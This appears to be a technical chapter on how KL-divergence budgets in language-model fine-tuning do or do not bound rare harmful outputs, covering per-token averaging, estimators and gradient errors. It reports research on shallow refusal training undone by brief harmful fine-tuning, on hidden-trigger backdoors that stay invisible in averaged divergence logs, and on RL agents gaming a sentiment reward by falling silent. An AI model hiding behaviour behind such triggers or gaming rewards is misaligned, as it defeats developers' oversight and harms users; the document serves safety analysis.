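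A finite KL(P‖Q) prevents the model from completely losing any behavior the reference model has. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) applies this to a model that learns from text containing some false statements. If the divergence from the text to the model is finite, the model must give false statements some probability. The same property preserves some chance of harmful outputs, but also some chance of refusals. A limit on KL(Q‖P) allows the model to stop refusing altogether if the limit is at least −ln(1 − r), where r is the reference model's probability of refusing. If the reference refuses half the time, this threshold is 0.69 nats.

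Limiting both directions of the KL divergence barely improves the guarantee for rare harms over limiting KL(Q‖P) alone. *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (2021) studies the Jeffreys divergence, which is the sum of KL(Q‖P) and KL(P‖Q). For a reference distribution whose extremes follow a power law, the worst-case probability of exceeding a level x falls only in proportion to 1/ln x. If a harm has a one-in-a-million probability under the reference model, a budget of 0.1 nats for the sum limits its probability to 1.1%, compared with 1.2% for the same budget on KL(Q‖P) alone.

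### Common harms

The same formula gives a useful guarantee when the budget is small compared with the harm's original probability. If p is 1% and K is 0.001 nats, q is at most 1.5%, whereas Pinsker's inequality gives a limit of 3.2%. If p is 10% and K is 0.01 nats, q is at most 14.5%. To guarantee that a 1% harm no more than doubles, a developer needs a budget of about 0.004 nats for the whole output. That is strict, but it is 10,000 times the budget that gives the same guarantee for a one-in-a-million harm.

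Atar, Chowdhary and Dupuis (2013) draw the same distinction in *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Rényi divergence*. They say KL methods give tight bounds on ordinary probabilities, but call the underlying formula "not useful" for rare events, where relative error usually matters more than absolute error.

A developer can also measure a 1% harm directly. About 10,000 responses are enough to estimate its rate to within 0.2 percentage points, so the KL limit replaces a test the developer could already run. The limit's advantage is that it covers every set of outputs at once, including harms nobody has thought to test for. With a budget of 0.001 nats, no set of outputs with a total probability of 1% or less under the reference model can exceed 1.5% under the updated one.

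## How does divergence add up over a long output?

The budgets calculated so far cover a whole output, but training software measures divergence one token at a time, and many logs report only a per-token average. The divergence for the whole output is the sum of the per-token values, or the average multiplied by the number of tokens. Over a long response, a per-token average that looks negligible can add up to a total large enough to allow a rare harm to become certain.

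### The chain rule

Because token probabilities multiply, the log ratio of a whole output is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens. Averaging this sum over outputs of the updated model gives the chain rule:

KL(Q‖P) = Σₜ E[ KL( Q(· | prefix) ‖ P(· | prefix) ) ], summed over positions t = 1 to T.

The prefix at position t is the prompt plus the first t − 1 tokens of the output, and E is the average over prefixes sampled from Q, the updated model. The sequence-level divergence is therefore the expected sum of the per-token divergences along the updated model's outputs. Li and colleagues prove the rule for the opposite direction of the divergence, which averages over prefixes sampled from the other model.

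Suppose the reference model refuses a certain request 999 times in 1,000, and the first token settles whether it refuses. An update raises the probability of a complying first token from 0.1% to 50% and changes nothing else. The divergence at the first token is

0.5 · ln(0.5/0.001) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.999) = 2.76 nats.

Each later token adds zero divergence, because the two models make the same predictions after any given prefix. The total is therefore 2.76 nats regardless of the response's length.

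The total depends on which model generates the prefixes. If the update also shifts the distribution of the token after a complying start by 0.2 nats, this adds 0.1 nats to the total, because the updated model complies half the time. Averaging over the reference model's outputs would count the same shift as 0.0002 nats, because that model complies only one time in 1,000.

Only the tokens an agent writes add to the divergence. User replies and tool results come from the environment, which responds the same way to the same text whichever model wrote it, so their log ratios are zero. Cohen and colleagues define their limit for the worst possible sequence of observations, so it holds whatever the environment returns.

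### A cap on every token

If the divergence is at most d at every token, after every prefix, the total over T tokens is at most d × T. Bold totals in the table are above 13.8 nats, the divergence at which a harmful output with a one-in-a-million chance under the reference model can become certain.

| Cap per token, d (nats) | 100 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens | Length at which the total reaches 13.8 nats |
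|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.01 | 0.4 | 10 | 138,000 tokens |
| 10⁻³ | 0.1 | 4 | **100** | 13,800 tokens |
| 10⁻² | 1 | **40** | **1,000** | 1,380 tokens |

A cap of 0.01 nats per token allows a total of 1 nat over a short paragraph of 100 tokens, which still gives some protection. It allows 40 nats over a fairly long chain of reasoning of 4,000 tokens, which gives none, and 1,000 nats over a long agent session of 100,000 tokens.

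Limiting KL divergence to about 4 × 10⁻⁷ nats over the whole output ensures that the probability of a one-in-a-million harm at most doubles. For a 4,000-token output, that limit allows an average of 10⁻¹⁰ nats per token. Over the same length, the numerical mismatch between generation and training software alone adds up to about 0.002 nats, which is enough divergence for the harm to become about 400 times likelier.

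These totals are upper limits, which a model reaches only if it diverges by the full per-token limit at every token. The reference model's own harm rate, p, may also grow with length. If the reference model has the same small chance of starting something harmful at each token, p and the total divergence limit both grow in proportion to length, and the permitted multiple of p stays about the same while the harm remains rare. If p depends on the request but not on the answer's length, each added token raises the permitted multiple.

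### Why per-token averages mislead

In the refusal example, the total divergence of 2.76 nats averages 0.0007 nats per token over a 4,000-token response. A developer seeing that figure in a training log would probably conclude that the model had hardly changed, although it now complies with half of the requests it used to refuse.

Training logs often don't make clear whether a divergence is per token or per completion. The documentation for TRL, Hugging Face's widely used training library, defines the logged "kl" as the average divergence from the reference model "calculated on completions", which could mean an average over tokens or an average of each completion's total. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which describes a model for catalytic materials, divides the sum of the log ratios by the length T and calls the result equivalent to a single-sample estimate of the divergence on the sequence, but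 it is T times smaller than that estimate. With this per-token average, a logged value of 0.01 for a 500-token answer corresponds to a total of 5 nats.

A per-token average can also stay flat while the total rises. If training lengthens a model's responses from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens and the logged average stays at 0.001 nats per token, the total grows from 1 nat to 10. It is safer to log the sum of the log ratios in each response, averaged over responses. If only a per-token average is available, multiplying it by the mean response length gives the right total only if the average was taken over all tokens pooled together. Averaging within each response first gives short responses too much weight.

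*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) mentions dividing by length as a remedy for another problem, which is that text split into more tokens collects a larger total penalty. For example, a tokenizer may write "2024" as one token or as four. The chain rule is a reason to doubt that this problem arises in general. If two models assign fixed probabilities to whole texts, splitting the texts more finely spreads the same total divergence over more tokens, which lowers the average per token.

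### A teacher that falls silent

The teacher experiment by Cohen and colleagues shows how an agent uses a fixed KL budget over a whole episode. The base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, served as the reference model and also generated the student's replies. The reward was a smaller sentiment model's score for each reply, from 0 to 1.

The agent's network set the fraction of the remaining budget to use at each token. Before training, this fraction was one sixteenth. The software then mixed the agent's own distribution with the reference distribution so that the divergence matched that amount. After each token, it subtracted the chosen token's log ratio from the budget. During the first half of training, the researchers gradually raised the episode budget from zero to 10 or 20 nats. They trained three agents with 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because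 it earned much less reward than the others.

With a limit of 20 nats, the agents learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and scores 0.5, and two silent parties can exchange many empty replies within 256 tokens. The agents also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted in even more replies. Most of the divergence from both changes came in the first few replies. Once a transcript contains several empty turns, the reference model also predicts another one, so the log ratio for continuing the pattern is close to zero. A limit of 10 nats was too low for the agents to change the spacing or make silence certain, but they used almost all of it and did make silence more likely.

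The researchers had another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compare pairs of transcripts.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model against 20-nat agents | reference, 88.7% | reference, 96.0% |
| Reference model against 10-nat agents | reference, 84.7% | reference, 71.0% |
| 10-nat agents against 20-nat agents | 10-nat, 82.3% | 10-nat, 85.7% |

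Cohen and colleagues then retrained the agents on episodes of 512 tokens with the same limits on total divergence. The share of empty teacher replies stayed about the same with a limit of 10 nats and rose with 20, even though the average divergence per token had halved. A limit of 20 nats over 512 tokens allows the same per-token average as 10 nats over 256, about 0.04, but it led to a more complete switch to empty replies. For this reason, the team advises developers to think in terms of total divergence.

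A silent teacher is unhelpful rather than dangerous, and the judge was a weak model by current standards. But the same calculation applies to worse behaviour. If the reference model will continue a pattern once it has started, the pattern adds little divergence after the first few steps. The switch can also come late. Cohen and colleagues point out that an agent can imitate the reference model for a long time and then use its whole divergence budget. Low divergence in the first hour of an agent's work therefore limits the second hour only to the budget that remains.

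### Error bounds that grow with the square of the length

Length causes a different problem in the theory of training. To save time, a trainer generates a batch of responses with a recent copy of the model and uses them for several updates. It reweights these old responses one token at a time to estimate how much an update improves the reward. This estimate ignores that a different early token leads to different later text. Li and colleagues study how large this error can be.

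The classical bound multiplies two quantities at each position. One is the effect that a changed choice of token can have on the expected reward, which is proportional to ε, the largest total variation distance at any token. The other is how far the distribution of prefixes has already drifted, which is at most (t − 1)ε at position t. Adding the products over all positions gives a multiple of 0 + 1 + … + (T − 1), so the bound grows with the square of the length:

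error ≤ 2T(T − 1)ε².

If the KL divergence at every token is at most d, then ε² is at most d/2 by Pinsker's inequality, so the error is at most T(T − 1)d. At T = 4,096 and d = 10⁻⁴, this bound is about 1,677, although the reward can never exceed 1.

Li and colleagues obtain smaller values by using more information about the divergence.

| Information used | Growth with length, other quantities fixed | Bound at T = 4,096 and d = 10⁻⁴ |
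|---|---|---|
| Largest divergence at a token (classical) | T² | 1,677 |
| The same, with the chain rule applied to prefixes | T^1.5 | 35.0 |
| Also a total divergence of 0.01 nats per response | T | 8.2 |
| Also direct measurements of total variation | T | 4.1 |

The classical argument converts KL to total variation at each token and then adds up the distances, so its bound on the drift grows linearly with t. The first improvement is to add up the KL across tokens and then apply Pinsker's inequality once, which gives a bound that grows only with the square root of t.

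Even the smallest value in the table is four times the whole range of the reward. With d = 10⁻⁴, the classical bound is below 1 only for responses of up to 100 tokens, and the T^1.5 bound only for responses of up to about 380. At 4,096 tokens, the T^1.5 bound is below 1 only if d is below about 3 × 10⁻⁶.

Their training method, Trust Region Masking, excludes a whole response from an update if the divergence at any of its tokens exceeds a threshold. A variant applies the threshold to the response's average divergence, but a small average does not guarantee a small maximum. In experiments on mathematics problems, training remained stable with a threshold of 0.05 nats on the maximum or 0.001 nats on the average. The first threshold is 500 times the d in the table, and the second allows a total of 4.1 nats over 4,096 tokens, so the bounds do not explain the stability. A threshold on the maximum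 discards long responses more often than short ones, because they contain more tokens that might exceed it.

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same T(T − 1) growth. They also derive a second bound, which is four times the largest reward times the total variation, summed over the tokens in each response and averaged over responses. They call this averaged sum the average token-level divergence, although it isn't averaged over tokens. If the total variation is the same at every token, the second bound grows in proportion to T.

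All of these results limit the error in an estimated reward, not the probability of harm. The divergence they use is between the model in training and a recent copy of itself, averaged over the copy's outputs. For a harmful event, length affects the guarantee through the total divergence budget, which grows at most in proportion to T, so the squared growth doesn't apply.

### Stricter limits on early tokens

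Under the chain rule, a nat of divergence uses the same amount of the KL budget at the first token as at the four-thousandth. Its effect on the output can be very different, though, since an early token influences everything written after it. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in the bound on reward error, each token's divergence has a coefficient proportional to the number of tokens still to come.

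The CPPO method therefore sets a stricter total variation threshold at the beginning of a response than at the end. For most of the models, the threshold rises steadily from 0.15 to about 0.19. CPPO also keeps a running weighted average of the divergence so far. When this average exceeds a second limit, 0.015 for one of the models, CPPO allows less divergence at the next token.

CPPO achieved higher accuracy than a uniform threshold on four models from the Qwen3 family, tested on problems from three years of a mathematics competition. The gain was 1.9 to 3.7 percentage points on the three smaller models. On the largest, which could write responses of about 16,000 tokens, accuracy rose from 49.2% to 54.8%. Each of CPPO's two mechanisms helped on its own. Assigning the same thresholds to positions at random lowered accuracy, which suggests that their order matters as well as their variation.

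CPPO's formal guarantee remains vacuous at these lengths. For an 8,000-token response with the settings above, the bound on the reward error is about 360,000. Like the Tmax threshold, CPPO limits single updates rather than the total distance from a tested reference. The experiments support using stricter early limits to improve training on mathematics, but they did not measure harm.

Sometimes the tokens that need constraining come late in the response. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) studies training without answer keys, in which a response earns reward if its final answer agrees with the majority of the model's other attempts. Changing the reasoning adds divergence at many tokens, while changing the final answer adds it at only a few, so a per-token KL penalty favours a model that leaves its reasoning nearly intact and learns to settle on one popular answer at the end. *Se-DPO* (2026),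 which covers training from pairs of preferred and rejected responses, learns a separate penalty strength for each token. For safety, the right strength at each token depends on where in a response the model commits itself to the harmful act.

### Refusal and the first few tokens

For harmful requests in chat, that point often comes at the start of the answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared safety-trained chat models with their base models. On a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, base Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time. When the researchers forced its answers to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. For base Gemma-7B, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Neither base model had any safety training, but both had learned from ordinary text that a refusal usually continues as a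 refusal.

On harmful answers, the chat models diverged from their base models much more at the first few tokens than at later ones, so safety training had mostly changed how answers begin. Llama-2-7B-Chat completed a harmful answer harmfully 42% of the time when given its first five tokens, and 57% of the time when given its first 40.

Further training can quickly undo a change of this kind. After six steps of fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the chat model's rate of harmful answers had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%. The fine-tuned model again diverged most from the original chat model at the first tokens. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with a strong penalty for diverging from the original chat model on the first five tokens and a weak penalty on the rest.

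| Fine-tuning data, Llama-2-7B-Chat | Harmful answers, ordinary fine-tuning | Harmful answers, first five tokens protected |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| Harmful examples with a hidden trigger, tested with the trigger | 90.9% | 10.9% |
| Harmless dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% |

On the summaries, the protected model learned the task almost as well as the unprotected one, scoring 50.1 against 51.7. This is the only position-weighted method described here with direct evidence about harm. The evidence concerns harms that occur in a large share of answers to harmful requests, and a test on 330 prompts can't detect a one-in-a-million failure.

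Models that reason before answering show a similar sensitivity. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tracked internal activity associated with refusal in small reasoning models. The signal was partly intact while the models processed a harmful request, then dropped sharply at the first token they generated, usually a word such as "Okay". Forcing a single safety-related token at that position reduced unsafe answers from 49% to 20% in one model and from 37% to 4% in another. Longer safety phrases were not consistently better. An artificial token trained for this position lowered the second model's rate to 2.2%, but the rate was 41.9% when a token trained in the same way was placed at the start of the prompt. The first-position token was less effective against deliberately constructed attacks, about a quarter of which still succeeded on that model.

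Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer an explanation for the concentration on early tokens. After the opening words of a refusal, the base model already gives high probability to the rest of it, so training has little to correct and the later tokens produce only small updates. The model also tends to continue harmful text, wherever it begins. In their experiments, a short harmful passage inserted into the middle of a refusal could make the rest of the response harmful. A limit on the first five tokens does not prevent this, and an agent's harmful action may come thousands of tokens after a harmless start.

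Safety training can reach further into a response. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained a model on examples that start harmfully and then return to a refusal. This cut the rate of harmful completions from 42% to 2.8% when five harmful tokens were supplied, and from 57% to 4.5% when 40 were supplied. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how far training lowers the log-probability of each token in unsafe responses. Its method raised the average reduction between positions 20 and 100 from 3.3 to 9.0. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which presents a method for reasoning models, reports that divergence from the base model stays high throughout responses to safety prompts and low on general ones.

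A KL budget gives more protection when the reference model is trained in this way. If the reference model assigns low probability to a harmful response only at the first token, an update needs a large divergence only to change the opening, as in the 2.76-nat example, and the harmful continuation adds almost none. If the probability is low at every token, each step adds to the total divergence. The measurements above cover particular unsafe texts, though, and an update could favor another harmful wording to which the reference model assigns a higher probability.

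## How can a small average divergence hide a large change on a few inputs?

A KL limit protects the response to a prompt only if the divergence on that prompt stays within the limit. But *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) points out that researchers usually report an average over a set of prompts. A model can change completely on a few prompts while this average stays close to zero.

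### One prompt in ten thousand

Suppose one prompt in 10,000 contains a trigger, such as a particular product name. On these prompts, the reference model writes a certain harmful output one time in a million, and the updated model always writes it. On all other prompts, the two models are identical. The divergence is ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, on the trigger prompts and zero elsewhere, so the average is 13.8/10,000, or about 0.0014 nats.

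The average divergence of 0.0014 nats limits the harm rate over all prompts together, not the rate on each prompt. Both models receive the same prompts, so the average divergence is also the KL divergence between their distributions over pairs of prompt and response. The exact limit therefore keeps the overall rate of a one-in-a-million harm below 0.03%. In the example the overall rate is 0.01%, which is within the limit, even though the rate on the trigger prompts is 100%.

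KL is never negative, so changes on some prompts can't cancel changes on others. If the average is e, the divergence on a fraction f of the prompts can therefore be as high as e/f, when the models agree on all the other prompts. The table applies this to an average of 0.001 nats and a one-in-a-million harm.

| Fraction of prompts that change | Divergence on those prompts (nats) | Largest harm rate on those prompts | Resulting harm rate over all prompts |
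|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.001 | 0.023% | 0.023% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.01 | 0.16% | 0.016% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.012% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 9.5% | 0.0096% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 76% | 0.0077% |
| 1 in 100,000 | up to 100 | 100% | 0.0011% |

Concentrating the change on one prompt in 10,000, rather than spreading it across all prompts, reduces the total number of harmful outputs by only a factor of three but raises the harm rate on the affected prompts from 0.023% to 76%.

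The average also depends on who chooses the prompts. If the trigger appears in 1% of real traffic instead of 0.01%, the average divergence in use is 0.14 nats, a hundred times the logged figure. An attacker who knows the trigger can include it in every prompt and get the harmful output each time. Prompts missing from the developer's collection, perhaps because they are in a language it doesn't cover, add nothing to the average, so a limit on the average doesn't limit the divergence on those prompts. A limit that holds separately for every prompt and every sequence of observations, like the one in the teacher experiment by Cohen and colleagues, doesn't depend on which prompts are chosen.

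A random test set will often miss the trigger. A set of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing no example of it, and a set needs about 30,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of containing at least one.

### No function of the average limits the maximum

The same problem arises within a response. The chain rule weights the divergence at each prefix by the probability that the model reaches it, so a rarely reached prefix adds little to the total even if the model has changed a lot there. Li and colleagues prove that no function of the total can limit the largest divergence at a single token. In their example, one prefix occurs with probability s and has a divergence of 1 nat, and every other prefix has a divergence of zero. The largest divergence is then 1 nat, but the total is s nats, which can be arbitrarily small.

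This example shows only that the maximum doesn't have to shrink with the total, since a constant limit of 1 nat would also fit the example. Suppose instead that the total is fixed at 0.001 nats, and that a prefix with probability 0.001/M has a divergence of M nats. M can be arbitrarily large without changing the total, so no function of the total can limit the maximum. This holds for either direction of KL.

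Rounding errors can cause large changes at isolated tokens. In a mixture-of-experts model, a routing component selects a few sub-networks to process each token. Li and colleagues explain that a tiny numerical difference between the generation and training software can switch the selection. In their example, a token's probability falls from 0.9 to about 0.001, which means the divergence at that token is at least 5.9 nats. A divergence of 5.9 nats at one token in 10,000 would add only 0.0006 nats to the per-token average.

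In one experiment with Trust Region Masking, training was unstable with only a threshold of 0.1 nats on the maximum divergence or only a threshold of 0.002 nats on the average, but it was stable with the two together. These checks cover only the prefixes that occur in the sampled responses.

### How developers estimate KL

There are too many possible responses to compute the divergence exactly, so developers estimate it from samples. For a response y sampled from the updated model, let r = P(y)/Q(y), the inverse of the likelihood ratio.

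The simplest estimate is the log ratio, −ln r, known as k1. It is negative for any response that is less likely under the updated model than under the reference, so the average over a small sample can be negative even though the true divergence can't be.

Training software often uses k3 instead, which John Schulman popularized in a 2020 blog post:

k3 = r − 1 − ln r.

The extra term r − 1 averages zero over the updated model's responses, because the sum of Q(y) × P(y)/Q(y) over all responses is 1. The expected value of k3 is therefore still the KL divergence. Since ln r is never more than r − 1, k3 is never negative. When the two models are close, k3 usually varies less from sample to sample than the log ratio does.

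The third method samples the prefixes but not the next token. At each prefix in a sampled response, the software computes the exact divergence between the two next-token distributions over the whole vocabulary, then adds up the results. Amini and colleagues prove that this estimate is correct on average and that its variance is never higher than that of the log ratio. The method needs little extra computation, because the models compute all these probabilities anyway.

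The comparison of the methods used a small language model, GPT-2, trained to write positive film reviews. It covered 512 prompts, with 4,000 responses to each. The table gives the estimated divergence, averaged over prompts, and how much the estimate varies when it is based on one response per prompt.

| Method | Mean estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Log ratio (k1) | 6.76 | 0.16 |
| r − 1 − ln r (k3) | 6.28 | 2.54 |
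| Exact over the vocabulary | 6.76 | 0.11 |

The k3 estimate was the least reliable, although it is designed to reduce variation. The trained model still occasionally wrote a negative review, and because the reference model gave such reviews a far higher probability, the ratio r was very large. Amini and colleagues attribute the low mean to numerical errors in computing r. The estimate was most unstable for neutral and negative prompts, which is another difference that an average over prompts hides.

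All three methods require responses from the updated model. According to PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, k3 is still nonnegative when applied to text from any other source, but it no longer estimates the KL divergence in either direction. A developer who scores both models on stored attack transcripts therefore can't treat the average k3 as a KL budget.

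### What the estimates miss

Suppose an update raises the probability of a harmful output from one in a million to one in a thousand and reduces everything else in proportion. The divergence is

0.001 · ln(1,000) + 0.999 · ln(0.999/0.999999) = 0.0059 nats.

If a developer samples 300 responses to the prompt, there is a 74% chance (0.999³⁰⁰) that none of them is the harmful one and a 22% chance that exactly one is.

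The exact method's reliability depends on where in the response the change occurs. If the first token determines whether the output is harmful, the method finds the change in every sample. But suppose both models write a certain unusual opening once in a thousand responses and differ only in what follows it. After this opening, the reference model continues harmfully once in a thousand times, and the updated model always does. The harm rate again rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, and the divergence is 0.001 · ln(1,000), or 0.0069 nats. A sample of 300 responses has a 74% chance of not including the opening, in which case the method misses the change.

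| Estimate from 300 responses (nats) | First-token change, no harmful sample | First-token change, one harmful sample | Later change, opening not sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log ratio (k1) | −0.0010 | 0.0220 | 0 |
| r − 1 − ln r (k3) | 0.0000005 | 0.0197 | 0 |
| Exact over the vocabulary | 0.0059 | 0.0059 | 0 |
| True value | 0.0059 | 0.0059 | 0.0069 |

When the harmful output is missing from the sample, k3's estimate is about 12,000 times too small. The log ratio is slightly negative, which a developer would probably dismiss as noise. When the harmful output appears once, both estimates are more than three times too high. In the last column, every method gives exactly zero because the two models assign the same probabilities to all the text they scored.

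In a real update, ordinary changes in style would also hide the harmful change. If the total divergence is 1 nat and the log ratio is roughly normally distributed, its standard deviation is about 1.4 nats. The average over 300 responses then has a standard error of 0.08 nats, about 14 times the divergence that the harmful change adds. Reducing the standard error to the size of that added divergence, about 0.006 nats, would take more than 50,000 responses to that one prompt.

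A rare harmful output has to appear in the sample before either the log ratio or a direct test for harm can detect it, so the log ratio can't reveal it any sooner. But the log ratio can flag an output that no judge would have recognized as harmful. For this use, the largest individual log ratios matter more than the average. In the example, a harmful response has a log ratio of 6.9 nats, while every other response is within 0.001 of zero.

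### Why samples alone give no upper limit

Without further assumptions, even a large sample of responses can't give an upper limit on the KL divergence with 95% confidence, although sampling can do this for many other quantities. Suppose 1,000 sampled responses all have log ratios close to zero. The updated model might still write, once in 100,000 responses, a 10,000-token text in a private code, with each token e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times more likely than under the reference model. The log ratio of that text is 100,000 nats, so it adds about 1 nat to the divergence, but a sample of 1,000 responses would miss it 99% of the time. There is no limit to how much such a text could add, because it could be longer or even less likely under the reference model.

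*On the Estimation of Information Measures of Continuous Distributions* (Pichler, Piantanida and Koliander, 2020) proves that for any estimator of the divergence and any sample size, there are two distributions for which the estimate will, with high probability, be far too low. The distributions are nearly the same in a region that contains almost all of their probability. In a second region, so improbable that the samples will almost certainly miss it, they differ enough to push the divergence above any number chosen in advance.

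The theorem in McAllester and Stratos (2018), *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, is about estimators that see only samples from continuous distributions. A developer can also compute both models' probabilities for any particular text, but this doesn't help with texts the developer never scores. The paper also notes that if an event has probability 1/N, then N samples miss it at least a quarter of the time, and about 37% of the time when N is large.

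An auditor who can only sample from the reference model may also be unable to confirm that the divergence is large. McAllester and Stratos prove that N samples from the second distribution in a KL divergence, here the reference model, can't reliably establish a lower bound above ln N, even if the auditor knows the first distribution completely. With 3,000 samples, that bound can be at most about 8 nats, below the 13.8 nats needed to make a one-in-a-million output certain.

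### What extra assumptions and searches can add

A cap on the log ratio lets a developer estimate an upper limit on the divergence from samples, because it limits how much an unseen output can contribute. If N samples contain no large log ratio, the developer can be 95% confident that outputs with one make up at most about 3/N of all responses. If no log ratio can exceed 13.8 nats, those outputs add at most about 13.8 × 3/N nats to the divergence. Getting this below 4 × 10⁻⁷ nats, the limit that keeps a one-in-a-million harm from more than doubling, takes about 100 million responses. Testing directly for a one-in-a-million harm takes about three million, so the KL test loses much of its advantage even though it needs no judge.

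McAllester and Stratos give a standard confidence interval for averages with a known cap. If each sampled value lies between 0 and F, then with probability 1 − δ the average of N samples differs from the true value by at most

F · √(ln(2/δ) / 2N).

They apply it to a model's log loss, the negative log of the probability that it gives to a text. It also works for the exact divergence summed over a response. Suppose a developer mixes 1% of a uniform distribution over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens into the reference model at every step. No token then has a probability below one in ten million, so the divergence at any token is at most 16.1 nats. For a 4,000-token response, however, the cap is about 64,000 nats, and 10,000 responses give a 95% interval of about ±880 nats. The mixing guarantees that the divergence is bounded, as the interval assumes, but the resulting limit is too loose to be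 useful.

A sample with no log ratio above 13.8 nats doesn't establish that value as a cap. Pichler and colleagues stress that data can't verify the assumptions that would make estimation reliable. Those assumptions have to come from knowledge of the model itself. A generation rule that limits the updated model's probabilities at every token could supply such knowledge, since it also applies to prefixes nobody has tested.

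Li and colleagues' error bound requires a divergence limit to hold at every prefix the model could reach, which they check on sampled responses. They write that if many samples break the limit, the requirement is not met. If nearly all pass, that is evidence that the requirement is met but not proof, and the few that fail can still account for a large error. They suggest keeping the pass rate above 70% as a diagnostic.

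A developer can also search for bad inputs deliberately. A search program could supply the unusual opening from the example as a prefix, rather than wait for it to appear by chance, and compute the exact divergence at the next token, getting 6.9 nats in a single pass. Red teams, who try to make a model misbehave, could supply triggers in the same way, and an automated search could alter prompts to increase the divergence. The maximum divergence is at least as large as any value found this way. A failed search doesn't rule out larger values on inputs it didn't try, but if it can reliably find triggers that the developers planted on purpose, that is some evidence that few similar ones remain.

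Reporting the divergence separately for each kind of prompt also helps. If chemistry questions make up 1% of the traffic, an overall average of 0.001 nats allows an average of 0.1 nats on them, which a separate measurement would reveal. But the category's average can still hide a large change, because one chemistry question in 1,000 can have a divergence 1,000 times that average.

### Errors in the training code

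Even an accurate estimate of the divergence can produce the wrong penalty. To reduce the divergence, the trainer needs its gradient, which is how the divergence changes with the model's weights. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) explains a common mistake in computing it. Changing the weights alters both the log ratio of each response and how often the model writes that response. Software that simply differentiates the estimate treats the sampled responses as fixed and leaves out the second effect.

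For the log ratio, what remains averages exactly zero, because the probabilities of all responses always sum to 1. Such a penalty adds noise but doesn't hold the model near the reference. In a small simulation by Tang and Munos, the divergence rose during training meant to minimize it.

For k3, the result is the gradient of KL(P‖Q) instead of the intended KL(Q‖P). GRPO, a widely used algorithm that scores each response against others to the same prompt, uses k3 as its penalty. Each of the two penalties multiplies the gradient of a response's log-probability by a number, and Liu and colleagues compare these numbers. A larger positive number means a stronger push to make the response less likely.

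| Likelihood ratio Q/P | Correct penalty, ln(Q/P) | k3 as a loss, 1 − P/Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 1/2 | −0.69 | −1 |
| 1/1,000 | −6.9 | −999 |

The k3 penalty never exceeds 1, however much likelier a response has become. The correct penalty continues to grow.

The difference can be very large at the optimum. Suppose that one harmful response has a reward of 1 and a probability of one in a million under the reference model, all other responses have a reward of 0, and β is 0.1. Under the intended penalty, the best model gives the harmful response a probability of 2.2%. Under the reversed penalty, Tang and Munos give the best model's probability for a response y as βP(y)/(λ − r(y)), where P(y) is the response's probability under the reference model, r(y) is its reward, and λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The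 harmful response then gets a probability of 90%. If it were a million times rarer under the reference model, its probability would be about two in a hundred million under the intended penalty but still 90% under the reversed one. The calculation treats the whole response as one choice and assumes perfect optimization. A real training run might not come close to that optimum if it never samples the harmful response.

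The usual code for a per-token penalty also wrongly ignores how each token affects the divergence of later tokens, so an opening that leads to a heavily changed continuation gets too small a penalty. Tang and Munos find these problems in the TRL and Open Instruct libraries and in the published pseudocode for GRPO.

One correct method is to subtract the log ratio from the reward, as older RLHF code does, so that the reinforcement learning algorithm accounts for the change in sampling. Liu and colleagues prove that differentiating half the squared log ratio, known as k2, gives the same gradient on average when the current model wrote the samples and each response is treated as a single choice. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) combines k3's value with k2's gradient, so both the logged estimate and the gradient used in the update are unbiased.

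When an older copy of the model generated the samples, the trainer must also weight each sample by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the older copy. Liu and colleagues report that code that uses the estimate as a loss usually omits this step. *DeepSeek-V3.2* adds the weight to k3, which corrects the gradient. It describes the original error as especially serious for tokens that are much less likely under the current model than under the reference. Such tokens can also destabilize training. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025), which studies models that generate text by gradual refinement instead of one token at a time, reports sudden jumps in the gradient with k3 and steady training with k2.

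Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested four combinations in *A Comedy of Estimators* by training two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems.

| Estimate and placement | Correct gradient on average? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Log ratio in the reward | yes | stable |
| Log ratio as a loss | no | unstable at several penalty strengths |
| k3 in the reward | no | partial or complete collapse |
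| k3 as a loss | no | stable, but lower accuracy |

At a penalty strength β of 0.05, the correct method beat using k3 as a loss with the Qwen model by a relative 6% on mathematics questions and 19% on science questions, on average. With the Llama model, the gains were 16% on mathematics and 4% on science. These results show that two runs with the same β can produce quite different models. The experiments measured accuracy, so they don't show how the choice of method affects rare harms.

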